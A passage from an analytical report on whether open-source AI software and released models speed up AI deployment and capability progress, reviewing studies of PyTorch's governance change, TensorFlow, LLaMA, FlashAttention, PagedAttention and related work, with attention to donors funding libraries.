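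Yue and Nagle report a 25.7% rise in outside companies' participation, but they divide the increase by the level after the move. Measured from the starting level, which is the usual method, participation rose by 35%. Subtracting the change among unaffiliated people leaves about 28%. These figures are all fairly uncertain. The estimate for the transition months is statistically significant, but the one for the following year is not, because its margin of error includes no effect.

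The evidence is stronger for chip makers, and they account for the whole lasting increase. Their employees' monthly chance of contributing rose from 9.9% to 20.2%, while the chance for people at other outside companies fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.7%. Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47.1%, but their regression results imply about 100%. The published figure is too low because the calculation again divides by the later level and also includes the wrong coefficient.

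Yue and Nagle explain the pattern as the end of a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write special code to connect PyTorch to its hardware. While Meta alone controlled PyTorch, it could have dropped support for a chip after the manufacturer had written that code. Cloud companies and app developers faced less risk because they mostly used PyTorch's standard commands, which Meta was unlikely to change much. Sharing control therefore made the chip makers' investment safer but did little for the others. Nvidia was an exception and contributed less after the move. Yue and Nagle suspect that it had never worried about losing support, because its chips were too popular for Meta to abandon.

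OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after the move, and the excitement that followed might have given chip makers a separate reason to work on AI software. Yue and Nagle tested this by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. The gap between chip makers and other companies shifted in the chip makers' favour by almost 12 percentage points on PyTorch, but by less than 2 on TensorFlow. The difference of about 10 points is hard to attribute to a general AI boom, which should have affected both frameworks.

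There are still reasons to doubt the explanation. The increase began before the public announcement, and Yue and Nagle don't know which companies had heard about the plan. Chip makers outside the original board drove the increase, and they seem the least likely to have been told. Some of them may have been adding support for their chips anyway. Meta also kept some power despite the new board. As late as July 2024, only its employees could give final approval to code changes, although outsiders could propose them.

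Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, as several of its most active developers left the project. The drop is not statistically significant when compared with the whole earlier period, but it becomes significant if the analysis starts a month later, because Meta's activity had been growing before the move. It is also unclear whether giving up control caused the drop. Meta might have given up control because it wanted to spend less on PyTorch.

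Outside companies contributed more and Meta contributed less, so the net effect on the project was very small. A donor who counts only the new contributors a project attracts could therefore overestimate a grant's effect. A grant that helps a company's library become independent might bring in chip makers but also give the original company a reason to leave.

New contributors also may not do the same work as those who leave. Yue and Nagle divided the PyTorch code into 158 parts and compared activity in the six months before and after the transition. Where Meta made 100 fewer commits, other companies tended to make 24 fewer, so they were not simply filling the gaps Meta left. The comparison excludes parts where either group did nothing in one of the periods, so it may miss some that companies abandoned completely. It is still better evidence than the forum discussion that some work is neglected.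 A donor might achieve more by funding parts that several companies are leaving than by funding parts where they are all active.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A much larger deal could soon have the opposite effect on control. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which maintains Transformers and runs the Hub, for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). At the time, the platform had more than 18 million users and over 3 million models.

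Very little of what Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face funds library development. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, $11.9 billion is for the company itself and about $1 billion is for shares that encourage employees to stay. The $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's owners. The shares may keep experienced maintainers but don't add new ones. Any improvement in the software will depend on what Nvidia spends after the purchase. Huang promised better reliability, model evaluation and deployment tools, but didn't give a budget for them.

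Hugging Face had been wary of this kind of influence. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

If Yue and Nagle are right about hold-up, Nvidia's ownership could discourage other chip makers from improving Hugging Face's libraries. AMD, for instance, might hesitate to spend months on support for its chips if its main competitor could later neglect that support. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep working with all chips and clouds and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. But critics quoted in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips.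 The newspaper also expected other hardware companies to become less willing to rely on the platform.

The free licence offers some protection. If Nvidia neglected other chips, its competitors could copy the Transformers code and develop their own version. The Hub would be harder to replace, because its value comes from the millions of models and users already there.

NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has also asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. These inquiries don't mean the department will try to block the Hugging Face deal.

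The purchase was still pending in November 2026, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang, who had argued strongly for open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Kerravala reports that the board does not intend to bring Huang back. Whether Nvidia keeps its promises of openness now depends partly on its next permanent chief executive, whom it has not yet chosen. Delangue promised to continue supporting open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, but Hugging Face gave no further details about the deal.

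### What a grant would have to change

PyTorch's move was a change of control, so we can't use it to estimate what a $100,000 donation buys. Suppose a maintainer already spends ten unpaid hours a week on a library, and a grant pays for twenty. If the maintainer stops doing the unpaid hours, the library gains only ten hours a week, half of what the donor paid for. The maintainer may still be much better off and less likely to give up the project, but that benefit would only become visible later.

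Paying some contributors can also affect how much others volunteer. Yue and Nagle mention earlier research suggesting that companies' involvement in open-source projects can drive out community contributions. Volunteers might feel foolish working for free beside salaried developers. But Osborne cites research in which companies' presence attracted volunteers, who took it as a sign that the project was technically challenging. Unaffiliated people contributed to PyTorch slightly more often after the move, so there is no sign that the arriving chip makers drove them away. However, most of them made a single commit and left, so they may not be much like the long-term volunteers on whom smaller libraries depend.

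A convincing study of grants would compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones. Popular or well-run libraries are more likely to win grants and might have improved anyway, so applicants who narrowly missed out would be a better comparison than libraries in general. The study would also need to continue after the money ran out, because a year of rapid bug fixes is worth less if the bugs pile up again afterwards.

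The number of commits would not be enough to judge whether funding improved a library. A maintainer could simplify a library by deleting code, or spend weeks preventing a security problem, and make only a few commits. It would be more useful to measure how often a library like cchardet detects the right encoding. For serving software, researchers could measure how many requests a chip handles per second.

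Even those measures would not show whether Rai's claim is true. Osborne studied companies' motives, and Yue and Nagle studied contributions to code. Neither study measured whether AI reached products sooner or whether the best models improved.

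## Natural experiments: the releases of TensorFlow and LLaMA

PyTorch was already free when Meta gave up control of it, so that move couldn't show what happens when a company starts giving AI technology away. Two economists have studied releases that come closer to showing this. Both treated the release as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people or firms and not for others, so that researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them. Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, examined how Google's release of the TensorFlow library in November 2015 affected the market value of companies that use AI, which bears on diffusion. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, examined how Meta's release of its language model LLaMA in February 2023 affected research activity, which is closer to capability progress.

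### TensorFlow and the price of AI skills

Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. Theano, Caffe and Torch were already free, but TensorFlow was simpler and more stable, and it could run on anything from a phone to a large system with many graphics chips. The release was a surprise because the software was central to Google's business. This helps the study because if investors had expected the release, they would have bought shares beforehand, and a before-and-after comparison would have missed part of the effect.

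In Rock's argument, workers learn the difficult skill of training neural networks only if the extra pay makes up for the effort. An easier tool attracts people who would otherwise not have tried, and employers can then expect to pay less for the skill. Because skills and data are complements, like software and chips, the companies that gain most already own something that these workers make productive, such as well-organised data.

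Suppose a retailer has a forecasting system that brings in $5 million a year and needs ten specialists, who each earn $400,000. The profit is $1 million. If investors come to expect salaries of $300,000, they expect twice the profit, and the company's value rises immediately. Rock calls this a price effect because only the system's price has changed.

Rock measured AI skills using data from LinkedIn, where members list their skills. From 52 million skill records and 180 million job records, he counted the AI skills at each publicly traded company in each quarter from 2014 to 2017. He matched these counts with the companies' financial accounts and left out Google. More than half of the companies had no AI skills when TensorFlow came out.

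His main comparison is a form of difference-in-differences in which companies differ in how many AI skills they have:

$$MV_{it} = \beta_1 TA_{it} + \beta_2 HK_{it} + \beta_3 AI_{it} + \beta_4\,(\mathrm{Post}_t \times AI_{it}) + \gamma X_{it} + \mu_i + \nu_t + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $MV$ is the market value of company $i$ in quarter $t$, $TA$ is the book value of its assets, $HK$ is based on its workers' total years of education, $AI$ is the logarithm of its number of AI skills, and $X$ covers other skills. The term $\mu_i$ removes lasting differences between companies, $\nu_t$ removes anything that affected all of them in the same quarter, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\mathrm{Post}$ is 0 before TensorFlow's launch and 1 afterwards, so $\beta_4$ measures how much the value investors placed on AI skills rose after the launch.

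Rock estimates $\beta_4$ at $1.12 billion when the equation includes the fullest set of other skills. Because $AI$ is a logarithm, a 1% increase in AI skills corresponds to about a hundredth of that, or $11 million, the paper's headline figure. Rock equates a 100% increase with the full $1.12 billion, but doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by only 0.69, so a doubling corresponds to about $780 million.

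Other versions of the analysis produce quite different figures:

| Comparison | Extra market value after the launch | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, allowing for other skills | $11.2 million per 1% more AI skills | $4.4 million |
| All companies, also allowing for market value in the previous quarter | $7.2 million per 1% | $2.7 million |
| Without the top fifth of companies by AI skills | $3.1–3.3 million per 1% | $1.6–1.7 million |
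| 605 companies with any AI skills, against a weighted comparison group | $1.6 billion per company | $0.75 billion |
| 60 companies with deep-learning skills, against a weighted comparison group | $14.3 billion per company | $4.9 billion |

The standard errors are large, and the 95% confidence interval around the headline figure runs from about $3 million to $20 million. Without the top fifth of companies, the estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level, so most of the evidence comes from a small number of companies that were already using AI heavily.

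For the last two rows, Rock used synthetic difference-in-differences. This method gives more weight to companies without AI skills whose earlier market values moved like those of the AI companies, and to the earlier quarters that best predict later ones. This should make the comparison fairer. But an average gain of $1.6 billion at 605 companies adds up to almost $970 billion, with about $860 billion of it at the 60 companies with deep-learning skills. It is hard to believe that one free library added that much, especially as the shares of large technology companies rose in 2016 and 2017 for many other reasons.

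The estimates also changed between versions of the work. Rock's slides *Engineering Value* (2021) put the main effect at about $33 million per 1% more AI skills, three times the later figure of $11 million, and described it as a 4–7% increase in market value. Rock also concluded there that companies in the middle of the range gained most and that TensorFlow had been "democratizing", but in the 2022 paper the companies at the top gained most. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but the $11 million figure is a very rough basis for estimating the value of a library.

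### Whether TensorFlow caused the rise

Rock's quarterly estimates of the value of AI skills began to rise around the end of 2015, about when TensorFlow was released, with no clear trend beforehand. When he repeated the analysis for other skills, the value of management, advertising and data science did not jump at the launch. The value of A/B testing and linear regression, which are common skills at companies that use a lot of data, rose slightly but not beyond existing trends. The value of deep learning did jump, but Rock warns that this could be noise because the estimates before the launch were very uncertain.

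These checks make it less likely that investors were paying more for all technical staff. They can't separate the effect of TensorFlow from that of general enthusiasm for AI, which would also have raised the value of deep-learning skills but not of advertising skills. Rock accepts that another event in the same period could have made AI skills easier to acquire. He points to Google searches, GitHub activity and new LinkedIn skills, which all increased around the time of the launch. But excitement about AI could have caused those increases too. In March 2016, for example, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in front of a huge audience.

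Companies with AI skills had also tended to do better than others before the launch. If that gap would have widened anyway, Rock's estimate is too high.

The skill counts have another problem. The 2021 slides count TensorFlow itself, Keras and PyTorch as AI skills, so an experienced engineer who added "TensorFlow" to a profile in 2016 would have raised the company's count without learning much that was new. Rock partly avoids this problem by grouping companies by their skills at launch, as in the comparison that leaves out the top fifth.

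Rock described earlier results from the same project in a 2018 interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* Each additional engineer at an American public company was associated with about $854,000 more market value. When he tried to isolate the effect of adding an engineer, he couldn't distinguish it from zero. Valuable companies employ many engineers, but that doesn't mean hiring one more makes a company more valuable. The TensorFlow study has a better design because the companies didn't choose when Google released the library.

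### Faster deployment, or the expectation of it

A rise in market value reflects what investors expected, but it doesn't measure how many companies put a new model to use, or how soon. Rock argues that cheaper skills made existing AI projects more profitable and made it worthwhile to start projects that companies had put aside. Only the new projects would count as faster deployment.

The profit from the retailer's forecasting system doubles when salaries fall, but the system was already running, so nothing new has reached users. Suppose the retailer has an idea for a second system that would bring in $3.5 million a year and also need ten specialists. At the old salary it would lose $500,000 a year, and at the new one it would earn $500,000. If the retailer builds it, a better library has led to more deployment. Both cases raise the company's market value, and we can't tell from Rock's data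 how much of the increase came from each.

If companies had quickly put new AI systems to work, their productivity might have risen. After controlling for a company's assets and workforce, Rock found no clear relationship between AI skills and either revenue or value added (roughly, revenue minus the cost of materials). He ruled out a productivity gain as the main explanation for the higher market values and attributed them mainly to the price effect.

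This is a weak test of TensorFlow's effect, however. Rock related AI skills to productivity over the whole period from 2014 to 2017. For market value, he estimated separately whether the relationship became stronger after the launch, but he didn't do this for productivity. The period also ends only about two years after the release, and companies can take far longer to reorganise their work around a new technology. The effect of a few successful systems could easily be too small to detect in a large company's revenue. The result therefore gives no sign of rapid deployment, but it doesn't rule out that the release led some projects to start earlier.

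Rock also tested whether investors were betting on companies whose employees did work that machine learning could help with or take over. These companies' values did not rise after the launch, and they started to fall towards the end of the period. So the increase went to companies with people who could build AI systems, which gives some support to Rai's view that a shortage of skills and tools holds deployment back.

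Rai also claims an indirect effect, that visible profits from AI attract more investment in stronger systems. Rock's results suggest that investors respond quickly to a library's release, but the companies they valued more highly were those that used AI. Rock left out Google, the frontier developer most directly involved, and did not track whether the new money went into research or chips.

### LLaMA and research on GitHub

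On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody leaked them online. People could then experiment with trained models that would have cost them millions of dollars to produce, whereas TensorFlow had given them tools for training their own.

Habibi compared about 6,400 researchers who worked on large language models with about 4,800 people who contributed to projects outside AI on GitHub, the site where programmers share and develop code. He used the non-AI group to account for holidays and other influences on programmers in general. Over the 21 weeks of data, he estimated that the release increased the number of actions the language-model researchers recorded on GitHub by 40% to 140%.

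That is a large effect, but 21 weeks is too short to tell whether it lasted. Researchers may have rushed to try LLaMA and then returned to their usual pace, or they may have brought forward experiments they would have done later with another model. The data also can't show whether the increase was a level effect or a growth effect, the distinction used earlier for efficiency gains.

Habibi examined whether the two groups were already diverging before the release. He also considered conference deadlines, which lead researchers to publish a lot of code at once, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. GPT-4 is a serious alternative explanation because it increased interest in language models among the same researchers and helped people write code.

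The choice of comparison group makes this harder to resolve. ChatGPT came out less than three months before LLaMA, and language-model researchers had much more reason to respond to the excitement than people who maintained a web library, for example. Comparing these groups can't separate the effect of LLaMA's release from the effect of that excitement. It would help to compare language-model researchers who got the weights early with similar people who had to wait, although the leak left only a short period to compare.

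AI tools may also have affected the number of actions directly. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 to study how ChatGPT affected developers' work. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from February to May, which overlaps with the months after LLaMA's release. If language-model researchers started using ChatGPT for coding sooner than other programmers, some of their extra activity could have come from faster coding rather than the new weights.

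### Why more code is not the same as a better model

Even if LLaMA caused the whole increase in GitHub activity, we couldn't use that increase to estimate progress at the frontier. Like the PyTorch commits, actions on GitHub are a rough measure of work. A project can attract a lot of activity because it is useful to many people, and an important idea may take only a few lines of code.

Much of the early work on LLaMA aimed to get it running. The llama.cpp library began in March 2023 as a way to use the model on an ordinary laptop. That is diffusion, although it would look like research if we measured activity by counting code. Others worked on improving the models. Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions by using answers from one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, was much more helpful than the original, but it imitated an existing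 model. Such work helps open models catch up with the most capable ones without advancing the state of the art.

The extra research could still improve the best models later, if somebody working with LLaMA found a method that also worked at a larger scale and frontier developers adopted it. Habibi's study doesn't examine whether either happened.

*Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, is more confident about the effects of the LLaMA release, which it also calls a natural experiment. Its evidence includes about 15,800 citations of the original paper, more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version and over 60 safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA. It adds that several of the resulting tools were later used in closed frontier models. If so, work on open weights has affected the frontier, though in safety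 and not necessarily in capability. The totals show that people used LLaMA, but without a comparison group we can't tell what the same people would have done otherwise. Some of the 60 studies would probably have used another open model.

### Which models companies release

Companies decide which models to give away, which limits what a study like Habibi's can find. Among the 86 models Habibi looked at, those 10 points better in quality than competing models were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. Large technology companies were more likely than others to release their models. These are correlations, but they make commercial sense, because a company can charge for a model that is better than its competitors' and so gives up more by making it free.

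Habibi turned this into a formal model of a profit-maximising company. The company weighs the money it can earn straight away by keeping its language model closed against the faster progress it would get by releasing it. After a release, outsiders help to improve the technology, and the company can use the improvements in its own products. Habibi also found that language models fit the research of many companies in different technical fields, so many outsiders might contribute.

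The model predicts that companies of middling size are most likely to release, where size means the company's share of all the applications that could use the technology. A simplified calculation gives an idea of why. Call this share $s$, and suppose that the outside help a company receives is proportional to $1-s$, the share of applications in other hands. The benefit to the company is then proportional to

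$$s\,(1-s)$$

A company with 10% of the applications gets a benefit of 0.09 on this scale, one with 50% gets 0.25, and one with 90% gets 0.09. The small company benefits less because it has few products to improve, and the dominant one because it has few outsiders to help it. Habibi's own model is more complicated but produces the same hump shape. He concludes that a moderately concentrated market may be good for open-source AI.

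Meta fit the description fairly well in 2023, when it had many products that could use a language model and no large business selling access to one. Google's release of TensorFlow was somewhat similar, since a popular framework could bring the company outside improvements and customers for its cloud service.

If companies tend to keep their best models private, the released ones that economists can study will mostly be behind the frontier. LLaMA was strong for its size, but GPT-4 was clearly better. We can learn from LLaMA's release what happens when researchers get a good model for free, but much less about what would happen if they got the best one. Unlike a company, a charity that pays for a library gives up no sales, so it could fund exactly the software that a company would prefer to keep to itself. We can't infer the effects of that funding from a result about companies' choices.

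### The two releases side by side

| | TensorFlow, 2015 | LLaMA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rock | Habibi |
| What became available | A library for building and training models | The weights of trained models |
| Who gained | Companies with AI skills, above all a few large ones | Researchers working on language models |
| Measured gain | Higher market value | More activity on GitHub |
| How soon | From around the quarter of the launch | Within 21 weeks |
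| Missing from the data | New AI products and the date they reached users | Any improvement in the best models |

The TensorFlow release is much closer than the LLaMA release to what a donor might fund. But Google had spent years on the software and its predecessor, DistBelief, and Google's name helped attract users. A typical grant improves a library that people can already download, so it wouldn't increase the supply of skills as suddenly. The study is more useful for the mechanism it suggests. If TensorFlow mattered because it was easier to learn, a donor who wants to speed up deployment should consider paying for tutorials and clear documentation as well as faster code. A frontier developer would gain little from the tutorials and documentation, since its staff already know how to train models.

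It is harder to draw conclusions about library funding from LLaMA's effect on researchers, because Meta had already paid for the training. Libraries probably contributed to the increase in activity, since researchers needed software to run and adapt the weights, but Habibi's comparison can't separate that contribution from the value of the model itself.

### Later releases

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures how quickly developers copied the code repositories of R1, Llama 3 and other open models on GitHub. It counts each person only once per repository, so a few enthusiasts can't distort the result. But copying a repository takes one click, so this measures interest more than research. The method for separating countries is also crude, because it assigns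 activity to China or the United States by the hour of the day and has no category for developers in other countries.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which is mainly about share prices, also reports that people used both open and closed models much more after R1 came out. Its figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. R1 may have contributed to this increase, but the whole market was growing fast, and the paper doesn't compare it with a similar market that R1 didn't affect.

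A study of a closed model has a clearer comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed 297 developers who named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and compared them with 8,908 who named the older Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. It concluded that the Fable 5 group did not get more work done. The developers chose their own models, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the study covers programming work in general, not AI research.

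Slow adoption is unlikely to be the explanation. The same study's searches found 13 pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and 4,639 in February, the month of its release, while those naming Opus 4.5 fell from 2,348 to 782. Some of these are false matches, but developers evidently switch to a new model within weeks. The study's result doesn't contradict Habibi's large increase, because LLaMA gave many researchers weights that they could inspect and retrain for the first time, whereas the developers who moved to Fable 5 already had a strong coding model.

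## Measured speed-ups, and whether frontier models use them

Share prices and GitHub activity are indirect evidence of what a library does. Experiments and benchmarks are more direct because they measure the same task with and without a tool. The history of individual methods suggests roughly how soon such gains reach the leading models.

### An experiment that took libraries away

*Nailing Prediction* reports on a private 48-hour contest that Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The 122 teams had one or two members each, and most participants were master's students at leading American universities. Teams had to predict which water pumps in Tanzania were working, using data such as each pump's location, funder and management.

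The researchers randomly assigned 61 of the 122 teams to a restricted group. These teams could not use library code for any model more advanced than a constrained linear one, which ruled out library versions of random forests and neural networks. They could still use libraries to prepare the data, and they could write the more advanced models themselves. The other 61 teams could use any library.

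The contest scored predictions by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model gives a working pump a 90% chance of working, the penalty is 0.11. If it gives the pump a 10% chance, the penalty is 2.30. The researchers then converted each team's loss $L$ to a scale on which a simple baseline scores 0 and the best entry scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

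Teams did almost 0.3 worse on this scale without the libraries. For comparison, the researchers reran the winning models on progressively smaller training sets. Losing the libraries hurt performance as much as removing 85–90% of the training data, and differences in effort didn't explain the drop.

Teams already experienced with modelling tools benefited most from the libraries. General data-science skills partly made up for not having the libraries. The winner in the restricted group focused on building useful variables from the raw data, while the winner in the other group tried several ready-made model types and kept the best. These results support the case for funding tutorials.

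Only 68 of the 122 teams submitted a score, 31 in one group and 37 in the other. The result would be biased if weak teams were more likely to give up in one group, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it. The ban removed a whole category of software, whereas a typical grant improves one library a little. The experiment measured the quality of a model built in two days, not how soon a water authority would use it. Participants expected the libraries to matter more than they did, which is a reason to be careful with people's own estimates of how much a tool helps.

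### FlashAttention and slow memory

Predicting pump failures is an ordinary business task. Training large models depends more on how much work each chip does, and FlashAttention is probably the best-known free program that increased that.

Attention gives every token a query vector, which the model compares with the keys of other tokens. With the queries, keys and values in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and vectors of length $d$, the steps are

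$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

The first step produces a score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 32,768 tokens has more than a billion scores. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the last step uses these weights to average the values.

The main problem is moving them to and from memory, not computing them. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip in 2022, had 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory. It also had tiny memories beside its processors that were about ten times as fast as main memory. The usual code wrote $S$ to main memory, read it back to compute $P$, then wrote $P$ and read that back too, so the processors spent much of their time waiting for data.

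Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided writing either table to main memory. Their kernel loads a small block of queries, keys and values into fast memory, does all three steps there, and moves on to the next block. Softmax makes this difficult because every weight depends on the whole row. The kernel therefore keeps two numbers for each row: the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum $\ell$ of $e^{s-m}$ over the scores $s$ so far. It combines the numbers from two blocks like this:

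$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1-m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2-m}\,\ell_2$$

Suppose the first block of a row contains the scores 1 and 2. Then $m_1 = 2$ and $\ell_1 = e^{-1} + 1 = 1.37$. If the next block contains only the score 4, the new maximum is 4, and the new sum is $1.37\,e^{-2} + 1 = 1.19$. Computing the sum from all three scores at once gives the same number. The kernel rescales its partial output in the same way, so the final answer is exact.

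Training needs the attention weights again in the backward pass. FlashAttention recomputes them from the blocks because that takes less time than fetching them from main memory. In a test of the attention in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The saving for a whole training run depended on what people had used before:

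| Model, trained on eight A100 chips | Hugging Face code | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 days | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 days | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |
| BERT-large | – | 20.0 minutes (Nvidia's record code) | 17.4 minutes |

FlashAttention is closer than TensorFlow to what a donor might fund. Dao and colleagues acknowledge support from the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, military research offices and many companies. They also built on existing attention code in Apex, a free Nvidia library. We can't tell how much later somebody would have had the same idea without the grants.

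These figures are now historical. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) presented a version for Nvidia's B200 chip that reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of the theoretical maximum. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a free language for writing kernels.

The B200 chip needed new code because its parts had not all improved equally. It can multiply matrices more than twice as fast as its predecessor, but it is no faster at computing the exponentials in softmax. For a typical block, the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles, as long as the multiplications. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial, on parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. Nvidia measured it at 3.6 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on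 long texts in the forward pass, and 3.15 times in the backward pass. A donor who pays for a fast kernel once can expect much of the benefit to disappear when the hardware changes, unless someone keeps paying for updates.

### PagedAttention and wasted memory

When a model answers a user, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory called the KV cache. OPT-13B, an older Meta model, stores two vectors of 5,120 numbers per token in each of its 40 layers, at two bytes per number. That is about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens.

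Early serving software reserved memory for the longest possible answer, because most frameworks require an array to occupy one continuous block. If the answer was short, the rest of the block went unused. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found that existing systems used only 20.4–38.2% of their cache memory to store actual tokens (*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*).

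PagedAttention splits the cache into small blocks that can be anywhere in memory. A table records where each request's blocks are, and the software assigns a new block only when the last one is full, so each request wastes less than one block of space. If a user asks for several answers to the same prompt, the answers can share the blocks that hold the prompt.

An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory has about 12 gigabytes left for the cache when it runs a model of this size. That is enough for seven requests if each one reserves the full 2,048 tokens. If requests average 400 tokens, allocating the memory in small blocks makes room for about 37. Throughput doesn't grow as much as the number of requests, since the chip still has to do the calculations for each one. Kwon and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems, without slower responses, and released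 the software as vLLM.

The method slowed attention kernels, because they had to look up scattered blocks. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM's own attention kernel was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, and that adding paging to FlashAttention-2 made it up to 37% slower at reading prompts. FlashAttention-3 didn't support paging when it came out. So the gains from two free libraries don't automatically multiply, and a funder could pay for the work of connecting them.

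Today's figures are much higher. In August 2026, vLLM (2026) reported more than 25,000 tokens per second per chip for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on Nvidia's GB200 system, counting both input and output tokens. On the same hardware, a team from Meta and Nvidia got vLLM to generate 10,100 output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-style models. An earlier vLLM test had reached 2,200 on the older H200. We can't credit the software with the whole increase, because the chips and workloads were different. The numbers also come from the project itself, and engineers at Meta and Nvidia did some of the work.

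### From faster code to days of progress

FlashAttention speeds up both training and use, since both involve attention. PagedAttention mainly speeds up use, because it manages a cache whose final length is unknown while the model is generating text. The main phase of training doesn't build up such a cache, because the model processes all the tokens of a known text at once. PagedAttention also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts.

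With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, FlashAttention's original speed-up on GPT-2 medium would have gained a developer about 150 days over Hugging Face's code, or 69 days over Megatron-LM. On BERT, the gain over Nvidia's record code was only 19 days. Much of this difference comes from the code each developer already had, and frontier developers are likely to have good code. All three figures are also rough because these models were tiny, and attention takes a smaller share of the computing time in wider models but a larger share when texts are long.

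FlashAttention-4 would bring progress forward by much less. If we assume that attention takes up a fifth of training time, making it 1.3 times as fast brings progress forward by about six days. If we also assume that generating attempts takes up a tenth of all training time, a serving library that doubles the speed of generation brings progress forward by about seven days. A library written for deployment could therefore help training as much as one written partly for training.

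Researchers can also use the saved time to train on longer texts. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on texts four times as long and still finished in 3.6 days, faster than Megatron-LM had with short texts. The model's perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5, which means it predicted text better. Longer inputs also enabled a transformer to reach 61.4% accuracy on Path-X, a test that involves tracing a path through an image. Earlier transformers had done no better than chance or had run out of memory. Faster code directly improved these models' capabilities, which Rai didn't expect libraries to do.

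### From public code to leading models

Kimi K3's attention design, KDA, builds on Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* introduced in December 2024. The two update their memory in much the same way, but Gated DeltaNet fades the entire memory at one rate, while KDA uses a separate rate for each row. Moonshot published KDA about eleven months after Gated DeltaNet appeared and released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, so the idea took 19 months to reach a leading model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes the same history and gives academic researchers much of the credit for developing such designs.

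Free code made this easier. The Gated DeltaNet paper extended an existing method for processing tokens in parallel and pointed readers to related kernels in *Flash Linear Attention*. But the library's contribution is hard to separate from Yu Zhang's. Zhang helped with the paper's figures and evaluation, and later became the first author of Moonshot's KDA paper. Someone with that experience could have rebuilt the kernels. Nvidia employed two of the three people who wrote the Gated DeltaNet paper, so the work was not purely academic.

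According to Interconnects, Moonshot says Kimi K3 uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. That would be worth about four months. The figure combines the effects of KDA, other design changes, better data and better training methods, and Moonshot doesn't say how much KDA contributed.

Muon, an optimiser, had a faster route. An optimiser is the rule that turns the derivatives into changes to the parameters. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 small to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. The derivatives for one layer form a matrix, and a few directions in it tend to be much stronger than the rest. Muon averages recent matrices and then makes all directions about equally strong, so each step also changes the parameters in directions where they would otherwise hardly move. It does this with a few matrix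 multiplications, which graphics chips handle well.

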